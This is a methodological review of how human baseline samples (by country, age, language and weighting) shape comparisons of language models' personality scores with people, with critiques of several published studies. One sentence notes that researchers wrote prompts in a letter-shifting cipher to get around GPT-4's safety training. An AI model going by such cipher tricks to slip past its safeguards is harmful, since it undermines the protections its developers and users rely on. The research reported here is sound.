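A researcher who compares a model with more than one country has to decide how much weight to give each country. The OECD makes the same choice in its education statistics. Its "OECD average" gives every member country equal weight, so it is useful for comparing one country with a typical country. Its "OECD total" is a weighted mean. For PISA, its international test of 15-year-olds, the OECD calculates the total by treating all members as one entity and weighting each country by its number of 15-year-olds.

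A combined baseline also needs a combined SD. The combined variance is the average variance within countries plus the variance between country means, using the same weights for both. With equal weights, the BFI conscientiousness data give a variance of 97.0 + 11.1 = 108.1, so the combined SD is 10.4. Using only the SD of the country means, 3.3, would give the model a z of about 4, which would be its position among national averages rather than among people.

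The next table shows the hypothetical model's position against four baselines. The last row is a rough estimate because its weights are approximate current populations.

| Baseline | Conscientiousness: mean (SD) | z at T = 60 | Openness: mean (SD) | z at T = 53 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One country (United States) | 50.0 (10.0) | +1.00 | 50.0 (10.0) | +0.30 |
| Pooled sample | 47.2 (10.5) | +1.22 | 49.4 (9.8) | +0.37 |
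| Equal weight per country | 46.9 (10.4) | +1.26 | 49.3 (9.7) | +0.38 |
| Weight by population | 47.4 (10.7) | +1.18 | 48.8 (9.4) | +0.45 |

A **one-country baseline** shows where a model would rank among respondents from that country. It suits a claim about a product's users in Japan, for example, and is the easiest baseline to check. It does not show how the model compares with people elsewhere.

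Comparing a model with a pooled sample is convenient, but it shows where the model would rank among the people who happened to take part, which few readers want to know. Each country's influence depends on how many participants the researchers recruited there. Americans are 16% of the BFI sample, and participants from English-speaking countries make up a far larger share of the large online files.

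**Equal weight per country** describes a person chosen at random from a country chosen at random. It prevents the largest samples from dominating, so it is a good default for testing whether a result holds internationally. But the 60 respondents from Cyprus count as much as the 2,793 from the United States, so errors in small samples have more influence.

Weighting by population comes closest to comparing the model with a person chosen at random from everyone in these countries, which is the comparison most people have in mind. It also needs better data than other methods do. India has about a third of the combined population of the 56 nations, and its BFI sample was 200 college students who answered in English. A three-point error in their mean would shift the baseline by about one point. The study didn't include mainland China or Nigeria, so even perfect weights wouldn't produce a world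 average.

In these data, the three combined baselines give z-scores within 0.08 of each other for each trait. Using a single unusual country as the baseline changes the z-scores much more than switching between weighting schemes does. That might not be true of a dataset in which one country supplied most of the respondents.

A simpler way to get a combined result is to calculate the model's percentile in each country and average those percentiles with the chosen weights. If the country percentiles are correct, the average is exactly the model's percentile in the weighted population. Averaging z-scores doesn't give the model's exact z-score in that population, because each country's z-score uses a different SD.

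### A reporting template

A reader can use the following entries to repeat the calculation and replace the baseline with another. The right-hand column describes how a researcher would compare the hypothetical model with Japan.

| Item | Example entry |
|---|---|
| Model and procedure | Model version, test date, full prompt, items per prompt, temperature, number of runs, treatment of refusals |
| Instrument | BFI-44, answers from 1 to 5, mean of items after reverse-scoring |
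| Language | Japanese for both the model and the human sample |
| Country | Japan |
| Human sample | 157 men and 102 women, a convenience sample of college students |
| Dates | Years of data collection, or the year of publication if those are unknown (here 2007) |
| Mean and SD | 37.82 and 9.30 for conscientiousness, as American T-scores; source of the raw American mean and SD |
| Weighting | None; for combined baselines, the countries and their weights |
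| Percentile method | Normal curve, or a count of individual scores |
| Precision | Standard error of the human mean (0.58 T-points), and the model's variation across runs and prompts |

If no suitable norm exists, researchers may be able to build one. Twomey and Johnson made their tables from 18,591 people's answers to the 300-item IPIP-NEO, and also give general instructions for creating norms for other countries, age groups and settings.

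The results should then appear under several baselines, which the researcher has chosen in advance. For the hypothetical model, with its score still fixed, the table would be:

| Baseline | People | Conscientiousness z | Openness z |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 2,793 | +1.00 | +0.30 |
| Chile | 312 | +1.05 | −0.18 |
| Japan | 259 | +2.38 | +1.10 |
| DR Congo | 192 | +0.46 | +0.78 |
| 56 nations, equal weight | 17,837 | +1.26 | +0.38 |

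The accompanying text might read: "On the BFI-44, the model's self-rated conscientiousness was 0.5 to 2.4 SDs above the average respondent's in each of the four countries. Its self-rated openness was above average in three countries and slightly below in Chile. Most respondents were college students."

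## The human samples used in published comparisons

Published comparisons with language models have drawn their human samples from visitors to a personality website, young adults in three Chinese provinces, paid survey-takers in their forties, and citizens of 65 nations. The papers usually describe the sample in their methods but write "humans" in their conclusions. Some, but not all, of those conclusions would change if a different sample were used as the baseline.

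### Nine recent models and one pool of website visitors

In April 2026, Shao and colleagues gave nine models the IPIP 50-item markers and six other questionnaires, on subjects such as moral values and social dominance. Six models came from American companies (Claude Haiku 4.5 and Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.4-mini, and Gemini 2.5 Flash and Flash-Lite) and three from Chinese companies (DeepSeek-V3.2, Doubao-Seed-1.8 and Kimi-K2). Each model answered every item five times in English and five times in Chinese, each time in a new conversation.

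The researchers used the 603,322 records they had kept from the open 50-item file as the human reference. They didn't select by country, and more than half of the records in the unfiltered file are American. They averaged each model's scores over both languages and all five runs, then standardised the result against the human reference records.

Models and people overlapped most on extraversion. The models generally scored higher on the other four traits, with the largest gaps on conscientiousness and emotional stability. Shao and colleagues present these gaps as descriptive and don't assume that the questionnaire measures the same thing in models as in people.

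Conscientiousness and emotional stability are also the traits that changed most with age in the American data from Cohen and colleagues. The open file doesn't record age. If its contributors had an average age of 25, like the visitors to Johnson's website, a baseline sample of adults with an average age of 48 would score about 0.4 SDs higher on conscientiousness and 0.5 SDs higher on emotional stability. A model one SD above the website visitors on conscientiousness would then be 0.6 SDs above those adults. Other data suggest a weaker age trend for emotional stability, so its correction could be much smaller.

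Averaging a model's scores over English and Chinese creates a mismatch too, because the people in the file answered in English. For example, a model that scores 4.5 in English and 4.1 in Chinese gets an average of 4.3, which doesn't match its score in either language. Models tended to score lower in Chinese than in English on agreeableness, emotional stability and openness, and higher on extraversion. An English-only comparison would therefore tend to show models further ahead of people on those first three traits. The difference between languages varied by model and was smallest for GPT-5.4.

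The models also left 13.3% of items unanswered across all seven questionnaires, with 17.2% in English and 9.5% in Chinese. Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite skipped 1.9% of items and DeepSeek-V3.2 skipped 37.8%. Kimi-K2 skipped 34% in English but 6% in Chinese. On the Big Five questionnaire, models skipped 27% of the emotional stability items, 25% of the extraversion items and 22% of the conscientiousness items, compared with an average of about 7% for agreeableness and openness.

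Skipped items can distort the comparison because a model's score is the mean of only the items it answered, while everyone in the human reference sample answered all 50. Suppose a model answers six items on which people average 3.6 and skips four on which people average 2.8. If it answers exactly as the average person does, it scores 3.6 against a human mean of 3.28. With an SD of 0.8, the model appears to score 0.4 SDs above the average person, even though its answers are the same. Recalculating the human mean for the same six items would remove this difference.

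Two details of the procedure could also have affected the scores. The prompt allowed a model to answer "N/A" to items with no AI equivalent, but if a retry produced a valid number, the researchers kept it. The prompt also named the questionnaire, which alone made GPT-4's answers more favourable in the experiment by Salecha and colleagues.

### ChatGPT and 19,719 website visitors

In *A Turing Test*, Mei, Xie and colleagues (2023) used the same 50 items and a smaller file from the same website. Their study appeared in *PNAS* in 2024 as *A Turing test of whether AI chatbots are behaviorally similar to humans*. They tested March 2023 versions of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, asking each item in separate conversations until they had 30 valid answers. They concluded that GPT-4's behaviour and personality traits were "statistically indistinguishable from a random human".

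The table shows the percentage of people who scored lower than each model. The last column converts GPT-4's percentile to a z-score, assuming a normal distribution.

| Trait | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4 | GPT-4's approximate z |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extraversion | 49.4 | 53.4 | +0.09 |
| Agreeableness | 17.2 | 32.4 | −0.46 |
| Conscientiousness | 47.1 | 62.7 | +0.32 |
| Neuroticism | 45.4 | 41.3 | −0.22 |
| Openness | 5.0 | 37.9 | −0.31 |

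The researchers compared the personality scores with the median and the middle 95% of the human scores. They ran the paper's formal Turing test on economic games, such as dividing money with a stranger, and not on the personality scores.

All five of GPT-4's scores are within half an SD of the average, so using a sample from a different country could put most of them on the other side of it. In Johnson's data, for example, the Romanian mean for conscientiousness is 0.50 SDs above the overall average, which is further above average than GPT-4 scored in this comparison. The example is only illustrative, because Johnson used another questionnaire. With a different sample, GPT-4 would still score within the ordinary human range, and GPT-3.5's openness would probably still be low, since it is about 1.6 SDs below the average.

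The neuroticism result is also uncertain because the human sample appears, from its 19,719 responses, to be the file that the IPIP warns has an unclear scoring direction. If Mei and colleagues used the wrong direction, GPT-4 was slightly more neurotic than the average visitor rather than slightly less.

### Early models and Johnson's volunteers

Jiang, Xu and colleagues (2022), in *Evaluating and Inducing Personality in Pre-trained Language Models*, gave six models a 120-item questionnaire built from IPIP items. Their human scores are averages over the 619,150 people in Johnson's file, most of whom were young volunteers answering in English. The researchers described GPT-3.5 and Alpaca as "nearly identical" to humans on every trait except extraversion.

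The table compares GPT-3.5 with the human averages. "Spread" is the standard deviation of one respondent's answers across a trait's items, after reverse-scoring.

| Trait | GPT-3.5's mean | Human mean | GPT-3.5's spread | Average person's spread |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Openness | 3.50 | 3.44 | 1.76 | 1.06 |
| Conscientiousness | 3.83 | 3.60 | 1.52 | 0.99 |
| Extraversion | 4.00 | 3.41 | 1.53 | 1.03 |
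| Agreeableness | 3.58 | 3.66 | 1.22 | 1.02 |
| Neuroticism | 3.12 | 2.80 | 1.69 | 1.03 |

A reader could easily mistake the human spread for the SD between people, which is needed to calculate a z-score. On conscientiousness, dividing the gap of 0.23 points by the spread gives 0.23. Dividing it by 0.57, the SD between Germans in Johnson's survey, gives 0.40, about twice the typical gap between two countries, so "nearly identical" overstates the similarity.

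The conclusion also depends on the country. Converting the 22-country results of Kajonius and Mac Giolla to this scale gives a mean for conscientiousness of about 3.90 in Romania and 3.39 in Finland. GPT-3.5 would score slightly below the average Romanian respondent and almost 0.8 SDs above the average Finnish one. Its lead of 0.59 points on extraversion is about one SD, so it is much less likely to disappear if the model is compared with a different country.

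A more basic problem is that GPT-3.5's answers were not consistent. On four of the five traits, their spread exceeded the roughly 1.41 that choosing at random among five options would produce. Yet Jiang and colleagues, who regard consistent answers as a sign that a model has a personality, conclude that both GPT-3.5 and Alpaca reach human levels of consistency. That is a fair description of Alpaca, whose spreads ranged from 0.87 to 1.08.

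A model's average score can look human even when its individual answers do not. BART, an older model in the study, had an average openness score of 3.00 with a standard deviation of 2.00, which is possible only if half the scores are 5 and half are 1. A model produces this pattern when it gives the same extreme answer to every item on a balanced scale, so BART's average would be uninformative against any baseline.

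### A Chinese sample with two descriptions

Huang, Wang and colleagues (2023) introduced PsychoBench in *Who is ChatGPT?*. It is a set of thirteen questionnaires for language models, including the BFI-44. They tested GPT-4, two earlier OpenAI models and two sizes of Llama 2 ten times each, putting many items in one prompt.

Huang and colleagues describe the human sample for the BFI in two ways. In the text, they say the answers come from six high schools in China and cite a 2003 paper by Srivastava and colleagues. In a table, they say the answers come from 1,221 people aged 16 to 28 in Guangdong, Jiangxi and Fujian, with an average age of 20. High school students are not usually as old as 28, so anyone reusing this norm should trace it to its source first. They warn in a footnote that their norms describe specific populations and not a representative global sample.

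| Trait | GPT-4's mean | Human mean (SD) | GPT-4's z |
|---|---|---|---|
| Openness | 4.2 | 3.9 (0.7) | +0.4 |
| Conscientiousness | 4.7 | 3.5 (0.7) | +1.7 |
| Extraversion | 3.5 | 3.2 (0.9) | +0.3 |
| Agreeableness | 4.8 | 3.6 (0.7) | +1.7 |
| Neuroticism | 1.6 | 3.3 (0.8) | −2.1 |

Huang and colleagues conclude that the models tend to be more open, conscientious and extraverted than "the average level of humans". For GPT-4, this conclusion is weakest on openness and extraversion. Based on the spread of country means in the 56-nation BFI data, a model should score at least 0.5 SDs above that average on openness, and 0.3 SDs above it on extraversion, to also exceed the mean of nearly every country. GPT-4's lead is too small on openness and borderline on extraversion.

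The gaps on conscientiousness, agreeableness and neuroticism are much more reliable. If the American age trends also applied in China, GPT-4 would still score much higher than adults with an average age of 48 on conscientiousness (by about 1.3 SDs, down from 1.7) and much lower on neuroticism (by about 1.5 SDs, down from 2.1).

When the researchers wrote their prompts in a simple letter-shifting cipher to get around GPT-4's safety training, its agreeableness score fell from 4.8 to 3.9. This drop of 1.3 human SDs is larger than most differences between countries.

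The studies by Huang and Mei and their colleagues reached opposite conclusions about GPT-4's agreeableness. GPT-4 was at the 32nd percentile of the website visitors but would be at about the 96th percentile of the Chinese sample. The choice of human sample can't explain most of this difference. For a score of 4.8 to be at the 32nd percentile with an SD of 0.7, the human mean would have to be about 5.1, which is impossible on a five-point scale.

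A likelier explanation is that Mei and colleagues asked one item at a time, while Huang and colleagues grouped the items together. In an experiment by Salecha and colleagues, grouping items raised GPT-4's agreeableness by more than one human SD. The Mei and Huang studies also used different questionnaires and may have used different versions of GPT-4.

### Other ways of using a human group

In *A comparative study of large language models and human personality traits*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025) at Tianjin University in China compared how much scores changed when models and a human reference group took personality questionnaires repeatedly, rather than how high or low the scores were. The models' scores varied more than people's, and the models also answered inconsistently when the researchers reworded the items.

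National averages matter less for a claim about stability. If everyone in a country rates themselves half a point lower on both occasions, the change between occasions stays the same. Answering habits can still matter, because someone who prefers extreme options will shift their ratings further when they change their mind.

Shao and colleagues, by contrast, found that their models gave highly reproducible answers under a fixed prompt. They had no human retest data, so their result doesn't show whether models are more or less stable than people.

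In *Not Yet*, Wang, Zou and colleagues asked whether models could replace human respondents when researchers develop questionnaires. They recruited 1,559 people through Prolific to take the BFI-2 and paid each $3.75. The respondents averaged 42 years old, much older than most website samples, and 49% were women. GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Llama 3 answered the same questionnaire using invented personal descriptions or lists of personality adjectives.

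The models reproduced broad patterns well but did worse on individual items. Item-level comparisons show errors that can cancel out in a trait score. For example, if a model answers one item a point too high and another a point too low, its average across the two still matches the human average.

The same study used a different human sample for its other questionnaire, the HEXACO-100. The 7,204 people in that sample had an average age of 31 and included students and firefighters. If a model resembled people more closely on one questionnaire than the other, the difference could come from the human samples, the items, or both.

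In *Large Language Models as Digital Twins*, Di Cursi, Boldrini and colleagues (2026) gave GPT-4, Gemma, Llama 3.1 and Mistral the posts of individual Facebook users and asked the models to complete the BFI-2 as each user would. As baselines, they used values drawn at random from a published distribution of human scores and the models' default answers without any posts. The posts did not consistently improve the predictions.

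In this design, an unsuitable population makes the models look better. If the published mean is 0.5 points away from the users' mean, the average squared error of the random guesses rises by 0.5², or 0.25. With an SD of 0.7 in both groups, that is an increase of about a quarter, which makes the benchmark easier to beat.

### Which humans models resemble

In *Which Humans?*, Atari, Xue and colleagues object to comparing models with "humans" without specifying which humans, because populations differ widely in values, thinking styles and views of the self. Internet text comes disproportionately from WEIRD societies, so a model trained on it could plausibly learn their outlook.

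Atari and colleagues compared answers from OpenAI's GPT with those of 94,278 people in 65 nations, which the World Values Survey collected between 2017 and 2022. They did not use the survey's unreliable Big Five items, which belong to an earlier wave. They asked GPT the survey's questions and sampled 1,000 answers to each. After cleaning the data, they had 262 variables.

For each nation, the study correlated GPT's average answers with people's average answers across all the variables. A high correlation meant that GPT tended to give high and low answers to the same questions as people there. Among the 49 nations with a measure of cultural distance from the United States, GPT's answers resembled people's less in nations that were culturally further away (r = −.70). The resemblance was greater in richer nations (r = .85).

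In an analysis that grouped nations by overall similarity, GPT was closest to the United States and Uruguay, followed by a group that included Canada, Great Britain, Germany and the Netherlands. It was furthest from nations such as Ethiopia, Pakistan and Kyrgyzstan. But GPT was an outlier among all the nations on two of the main dimensions of the data, so its answers were not typical even of Americans.

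They also tested thinking style. Asked which two of "shampoo", "hair" and "beard" go together, some people choose hair and beard because they belong to the same category, while others choose shampoo and hair because people use shampoo on hair. Choosing by category is more common in WEIRD societies. GPT's answers to 20 such questions were closest to those of people in the Netherlands, Finland, Sweden and Ireland. Nearly all the human data came from a website whose visitors chose to take part, so this comparison has the same sampling problem as the online personality datasets.

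Finally, the researchers asked GPT to list ten ways an average person might complete the phrase "I am". The lists emphasised personal characteristics over family and social roles, as people in WEIRD societies tend to do when describing themselves. This tested how GPT described other people rather than itself.

*Should LLMs be WEIRD?* (Zhou, Constantinides and Quercia, 2025) compared five models using questions from the same survey. It split the WEIRD label into its five parts and measured each with data such as years of schooling, income and political rights. GPT-3.5 aligned most closely with WEIRD countries, especially the Western and democratic ones, and BLOOM, a multilingual model, aligned least. Resemblance to Western countries therefore varies between models, so a result for GPT can't be assumed to hold for the others. These models are now old, so the ranking doesn't show how current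 ones would compare.

Shao and colleagues compared three models from Chinese companies with six others and found differences on some moral and personality scales, which they call exploratory. Nine models can be divided into groups of three and six in only 84 ways, so the lowest possible p-value was 1/84, or 0.012. After correction for 20 scales, at least five scales would have had to reach that minimum for any to count as significant. The study also had no separate Chinese human sample, so it couldn't test whether Chinese models resemble Chinese people.

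### Why the result may not extend to the Big Five

Atari and colleagues cite the 56-nation BFI study as evidence that personality varies between populations, but they didn't give GPT a Big Five questionnaire. Their finding that GPT resembles Western populations is therefore harder to extend to personality, though their warning to name the human population applies to any comparison.

One reason is that countries differ much more on some values, such as the importance of God, than on personality. A model can't closely resemble a Western personality profile if Western countries barely share a distinct one.

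The method also needs many variables. Atari and colleagues had 262, whereas the Big Five provides only five scores. A correlation across five scores must reach about .88 to be statistically significant at the usual 5% level. Comparing the 30 facets or the individual items would help, but the ranking of countries could still change with the questionnaire, as it does for Japanese openness.

Because chatbots describe themselves favourably, a search for the country nearest to a model would mostly find the one whose respondents gave the most favourable answers about themselves. If a model rates itself as more conscientious and less neurotic than the average in any of the 56 nations, the closest on both traits is DR Congo, which has the highest mean for conscientiousness and the lowest for neuroticism. That match would be no reason to think the model learned its personality from Congolese writing.

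### The baselines side by side

| Human baseline | Study | Instrument | Effect of another defensible baseline |
|---|---|---|---|
| 603,322 website records, no country filter | Shao and colleagues | IPIP 50-item markers | Older adults would probably reduce the two largest gaps |
| 19,719 website tests, 44% from the United States | Mei and colleagues | IPIP 50-item markers | Could reverse most of GPT-4's directions; GPT-4 would stay within the human range |
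| 619,150 mostly young volunteers who answered in English | Jiang and colleagues | 120 IPIP items | Could reverse GPT-3.5's lead on conscientiousness; extraversion is safer |
| 1,221 young people in China, source unclear | Huang and colleagues | BFI-44 | Could reverse GPT-4's lead on openness; conscientiousness, agreeableness and neuroticism are safe |
| Human reference group in the Tianjin study | Wang and colleagues | Repeated and reworded questionnaires, including the BFI | National averages matter little for claims about stability |
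| 1,559 paid respondents, average age 42 | Wang and colleagues, *Not Yet* | BFI-2 | Could change how well average scores match |
| Published distribution of human scores | Di Cursi and colleagues | BFI-2 | A better match to the users would make the benchmark harder to beat |
| 94,278 people in 65 nations | Atari and colleagues | World Values Survey | Already compares nations, but not on the Big Five |

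### Errors that recur

Mei and colleagues describe their personality sample as diverse because it covers 161 countries and regions, but the United States, the United Kingdom, Australia and Canada supplied 62% of the tests. They state that the 20 countries with the most tests cover 99.9% of the data, but their published counts add up to only 85%. Even at 85%, the remaining 141 or so countries contributed an average of 21 people each.

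A model that scores within the middle 95% of humans isn't necessarily similar to a typical person, because that range excludes only the most extreme scores. GPT-3.5's openness was in this range even though 95% of people scored higher.

Shao and colleagues describe the models' scores as more concentrated than people's, and Huang and colleagues use significance tests that treat ten runs of a model like ten people. Mei and colleagues point out that a difference between the distribution of scores from repeated runs of a model and the distribution across a human population is uninformative.

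Mei and colleagues describe the people who played the economic games as mostly college and high school students. Stanford University's news story *Study finds ChatGPT’s latest bot behaves like humans, only better* also applies that description to the people who took the personality test, who were visitors to a public website. A reader who relied on the news story could choose the wrong age correction.

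Some published comparisons leave out numbers that readers need to change the baseline. Jiang and colleagues report human means and the spread within each person's answers, but not the SD between people, which readers must find elsewhere before they can calculate a z-score. Shao and colleagues show the gaps between models and people in charts, but they also share the models' raw answers, so other researchers can score the English answers alone, leave out the skipped items and compare the results with human scores from a single country.

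## Models asked to answer as people from a particular country

When a researcher tells a language model to answer as a South Korean adult, the baseline should be South Korean adults, because the model is supposed to match them. Researchers use simulated respondents like this for cheap pilot studies and for populations that few surveys reach. The human average is the standard for judging the simulation, though it is only as good as the sample and questionnaire behind it.

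### GPT as Americans and South Koreans

Niszczota, Janczak and Misiak ran the most direct test, in *Large language models can replicate cross-cultural differences in personality*. In August 2023 they told GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 to play "an adult from" the United States or South Korea, and gave them the Ten-Item Personality Inventory (TIPI) in English or Korean. They collected 1,000 sets of answers for each of the eight combinations of model, country and language, using a very high temperature to maximize variation.

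The American averages came from Gosling and colleagues' sample of University of Texas students, although the prompt specified an adult. The Korean averages came from a study of political participation, so the two human samples may differ in more than nationality.

The main comparison was between American respondents in English and Korean respondents in Korean. Real Koreans had scored lower than real Americans on all five traits, and so did GPT-4's simulated Koreans. Each score in the next table is the sum of two items and can range from 2 to 14.

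| Trait | US lead over Korea, people | US lead over Korea, GPT-4 | GPT-4's error, US mean | GPT-4's error, Korean mean | GPT-4's SD as a share of the human SD (US, Korea) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Extraversion | 0.41 | 0.44 | +1.16 | +1.13 | 34%, 58% |
| Agreeableness | 0.96 | 0.74 | +1.53 | +1.75 | 33%, 45% |
| Conscientiousness | 1.38 | 1.00 | +1.77 | +2.15 | 28%, 42% |
| Emotional stability | 1.30 | 0.54 | +0.44 | +1.20 | 29%, 49% |
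| Openness | 2.30 | 0.72 | +0.67 | +2.25 | 49%, 54% |

GPT-3.5 did much worse. In Korean, 35% of its answers were in the wrong format, and its answers to the two items for each trait were essentially unrelated. It didn't reproduce all the differences.

### Direction, level and spread

A simulation can get the direction of a national difference right but the averages wrong. Even if both are right, it can understate how much people within a country vary. GPT-4 got only the direction right.

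Even that result is weaker than getting all five directions right suggests. The Americans had the more favourable score on every trait, so a model that described Koreans less favourably overall would get all five directions right from a single guess. The size of the human difference is also uncertain. The American lead in openness is 0.99 SDs in the TIPI data but only 0.08 SDs in Johnson's English-language data. In GPT-4's answers, the Americans lead by 0.72 points, or about 0.31 human SDs, which is too small by the TIPI data and too large by Johnson's.

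GPT-4's mean scores were too high on every trait for both Americans and Koreans. Niszczota and colleagues report errors from 0.73 points (American emotional stability) to 2.29 points (Korean openness), or 0.37 to 1.15 points on the TIPI's 1 to 7 scale. These figures seem to be averages of the errors in individual runs, so they are larger than the gaps between means in the table.

An error of this size can reverse a conclusion. GPT-4's simulated Koreans scored higher than real Americans on extraversion, agreeableness and conscientiousness. A researcher who used real data for the United States and simulated data for South Korea would get the direction of all three differences wrong.

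Niszczota and colleagues suspect that training on human ratings inflated the scores. The prompt format may also have contributed. GPT-4 saw all ten items at once, and Salecha and colleagues found in their experiment that grouping items made its answers more favourable.

The 1,000 runs stand in for 1,000 different Koreans, so their SD should match the SD among Koreans, which isn't required when a model answers as itself. The runs' SD was about half as large, and the SDs for the American runs were smaller still.

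The narrow spread of the simulated scores also distorts effect sizes. On conscientiousness, the simulated gap between the countries was smaller than the real one (1.00 points against 1.38), but its standardised size was about twice as large (1.10 SDs against 0.56) because the researchers divided it by the SD of the simulated scores. Dividing by the human SD gives 0.40 SDs.

### How much of the difference came from the language

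The main comparison changed nationality and language together, but the other combinations show the effect of each. On conscientiousness, GPT-4's simulated Americans averaged 12.57 in English and 11.71 in Korean, and its simulated Koreans averaged 12.43 and 11.57. Changing the nationality from American to Korean lowered the score by only 0.14 points in either language, while changing the language from English to Korean lowered it by 0.86 points for both nationalities.

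Language also accounted for most of the gap in agreeableness and emotional stability. When both nationalities answered in Korean, the simulated Koreans were slightly more agreeable than the simulated Americans, which is the wrong direction. Nationality had a larger effect than language on extraversion and openness.

The human data have the same ambiguity, because the Americans answered in English and the Koreans in Korean. If the Korean wording itself leads to lower ratings, GPT-4 could reproduce much of the human difference by responding to the wording, without any information about Koreans.

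### Everyday scenarios from six countries

People express the same trait differently in different places, so a questionnaire written for Americans may be a poor test of how a model portrays Brazilians. *Can LLMs Express Personality Across Cultures?* (Dey, Khanter and colleagues, 2025) introduces CulturalPersonas, a set of 3,000 questions about everyday situations in Brazil, India, Japan, Saudi Arabia, South Africa and the United States.

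For each country, GPT-4o drew ten social norms from 30 academic articles and wrote ten scenarios per norm, each with one question per trait. In one Brazilian scenario, a footballer misses a crucial shot in a local game in Rio. The agreeableness question is how the player might regain the team's trust, and the answers range from openly admitting the mistake to avoiding eye contact and blaming others. Two people raised in each country checked the norms and a sample of the questions.

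The researchers told GPT-4o-mini, Llama-3-8B and Qwen2-7B to imagine being born and raised in the country and to follow two of its norms. All prompts were in English. The researchers then compared the models' trait scores with Johnson's data using the Wasserstein distance, which is the average distance scores would have to move to turn one distribution into the other.

In the multiple-choice format, the distance between the models' scores and human scores was 12% to 34% smaller with CulturalPersonas than with five other tests, including the BFI and the IPIP-NEO-120. When the models wrote free answers, it was 4% to 17% smaller. Removing the country's name and norms from the prompt increased the distance for Brazil by 31%.

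These gains don't establish that the models can reproduce the differences between Brazilians and Indians. The people answered IPIP statements and the models answered scenarios, so the models' scores may have moved closer to the human scores because the scenarios drew more moderate answers from the models for every country. A stronger test would check whether a model playing a Brazilian matches Brazilians better than it matches Indians or Americans.

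The human data need checking too. They include 212,625 Americans but only 398 Japanese people and 98 Saudis. The American count is the same as in *Personality Alignment of Large Language Models*, so these data may share that dataset's suspected reverse-scoring error. Dey and colleagues report a distance of 0.85 between American and Brazilian conscientiousness. If the scale runs from 1 to 5, that is more than a typical human standard deviation and far larger than most published differences between countries.

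### Exaggerated and flattened countries

Chae, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Cultural Divergence Preservation*, measured the differences between simulated countries directly. They had four open models answer the IPIP 50-item markers as 300 people from each of Argentina, Australia and India, and used the open 50-item file as the human reference. For each item, they measured how far each country's distribution of answers was from the average of the three. They divided the result for the simulated countries by the result for the real ones, so 100% means that the simulated countries differ from one another as much as the real ones do.

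Prompts that gave only the country produced values from 265% to 501%. Detailed personas, with attributes such as occupation, religion and hobbies, produced 31% to 59%. Chae and colleagues point out that they drew these attributes from the same list for every country, which may explain much of the flattening.

The detailed personas were usually closer to the human answers overall, even though they erased most of the national differences. This is possible because those differences are small. Giving all three countries the same distribution of human answers would shift them by an average of only 0.13 points per item, while the simulations were typically off by 0.5 to 0.9 points. A simulation can therefore become much more accurate overall without reproducing the differences between countries any better.

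The same problem affects *DeepPersona* (Wang, Zhou and colleagues, 2025), which reports that detailed personas brought simulated citizens of these three countries 17% closer to human Big Five data. Its results for Argentina and India are also identical to three decimal places for two of the three methods, which suggests a copying error.

Chae and colleagues didn't test direction. If a model swapped Argentina and India, their measure could stay the same.

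Newer models have the opposite problem on a related task, where they underestimate the differences between societies. In *Large language models underestimate and partly misrepresent cultural variation in everyday norms*, Eriksson, Vartanova and Strimling (2026) asked GPT-5, GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro to estimate how acceptable people in 90 societies find 150 everyday behaviours. The estimated differences between societies were less than half as large as the real ones. For a typical behaviour, the correlation between estimated and real averages across societies was only .23 to .33. Prompts in local languages helped a little, but no model reproduced the difference between Algeria and Saudi Arabia, where people had answered the same Arabic questionnaire.

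The study concerns norms rather than traits, and the models estimated averages instead of playing individuals. But it covers far more countries than any of the personality simulations, and its results give little reason to expect that newer models have solved the problem.

Other studies of simulated survey answers also seem to disagree about whether models exaggerate differences between countries. *Improving Cross-Cultural Survey Simulation with Calibrated Value Personas* (2026) found that models playing a country's citizens fell short of that country's real position on a map of values. *When Synthetic Users Fail* (2026) found that country predicted simulated people's answers much better than real people's.

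GPT-4 both flattened and exaggerated national differences in conscientiousness. The average scores of its simulated countries were closer together than those of the real ones, but the simulated people within each country were far more alike, so the standardised difference was 1.10, compared with 0.56 among real people. With two groups of equal size, this means that country explains about 23% of the variance among simulated people and 7% among real people. Researchers who report that a model "exaggerates" or "flattens" national differences should therefore state whether they measured the gap in points or as a share of the variance.

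### When a match is circular

Simulated national personas can match published data because researchers used that data to create them. *Modeling Event-Conditioned Emotional Expression Response with LLM Agents* (2026) assigned American and Canadian personas trait levels drawn from published national averages, then compared the personas' averages with empirical benchmarks and called the agreement "strong psychological validity". *Benchmarking Psychological Dynamics in Generative Agents* (2026) adjusted personas from six nations using Geert Hofstede's scores for national cultures, and reported that differences between the simulated nations matched the direction of Hofstede's in up to 75% of cases. These results show how well the models followed instructions, but they aren't evidence that the models had learned anything about the countries.

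The circularity is harder to see when the prompt contains only a country's name. The main tables of national averages have been public for years, and a model may have learned them in training. If the model's scores match one of those tables, it may be reproducing the table from memory, including its errors.

Training text also contains beliefs about what people in each country are like, and these are a poor guide to measured scores. *National character does not reflect mean personality trait level in 49 cultures* (Terracciano, Abdel-Khalek and colleagues, 2005) compared 3,989 people's ratings of national character with average personality scores from self-reports and ratings by acquaintances. The ratings of national character were reliable but didn't agree with the measured averages. A follow-up in 26 cultures, *The inaccuracy of national character stereotypes* (2013), found only a weak relationship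 between the two.

People in Canada and the United States believe that Canadians are more agreeable and less neurotic than Americans, but measured differences between the two countries on the five traits are 0.2 SDs or less. Allik and colleagues describe a similar case in Italy, where people in the north and south both believe that southerners are warmer, although ratings of actual people show no difference.

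A model could pick up such a stereotype without reading a statement of it. Snefjella, Schmidtke and Kuperman (2018), in *National character stereotypes mirror language use*, used 40 million tweets to find the words and emojis that best distinguished Canadians from Americans. They showed these to people who didn't know their source and asked what the writer was like. The resulting profiles closely resembled the national stereotypes. A language model learns from the same kind of evidence, so its simulated Canadians might be more agreeable because Canadians write more agreeably.

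Niszczota and colleagues argue that stereotypes probably don't explain their results, because inaccurate stereotypes wouldn't help a model reproduce real differences. But they compared only two countries, which isn't enough to settle the question, because a stereotype that is wrong for most countries can still be right for two.

### Telling a stereotype from knowledge of measured scores

A better test would use many countries and concentrate on cases where stereotypes and measurements disagree. The 49 cultures in the study by Terracciano and colleagues are a natural choice because both kinds of data exist for them. The test could work like this:

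1. Have the model answer one questionnaire as people from each country, always in the same language, so that only the country's name changes.
2. Score every trait in its favourable direction and subtract each country's average across the five traits. A model then gets no credit for describing some countries more favourably than others.
3. Predict the simulated averages from the stereotype ratings and the measured averages together, to see which matters when the other is held constant.
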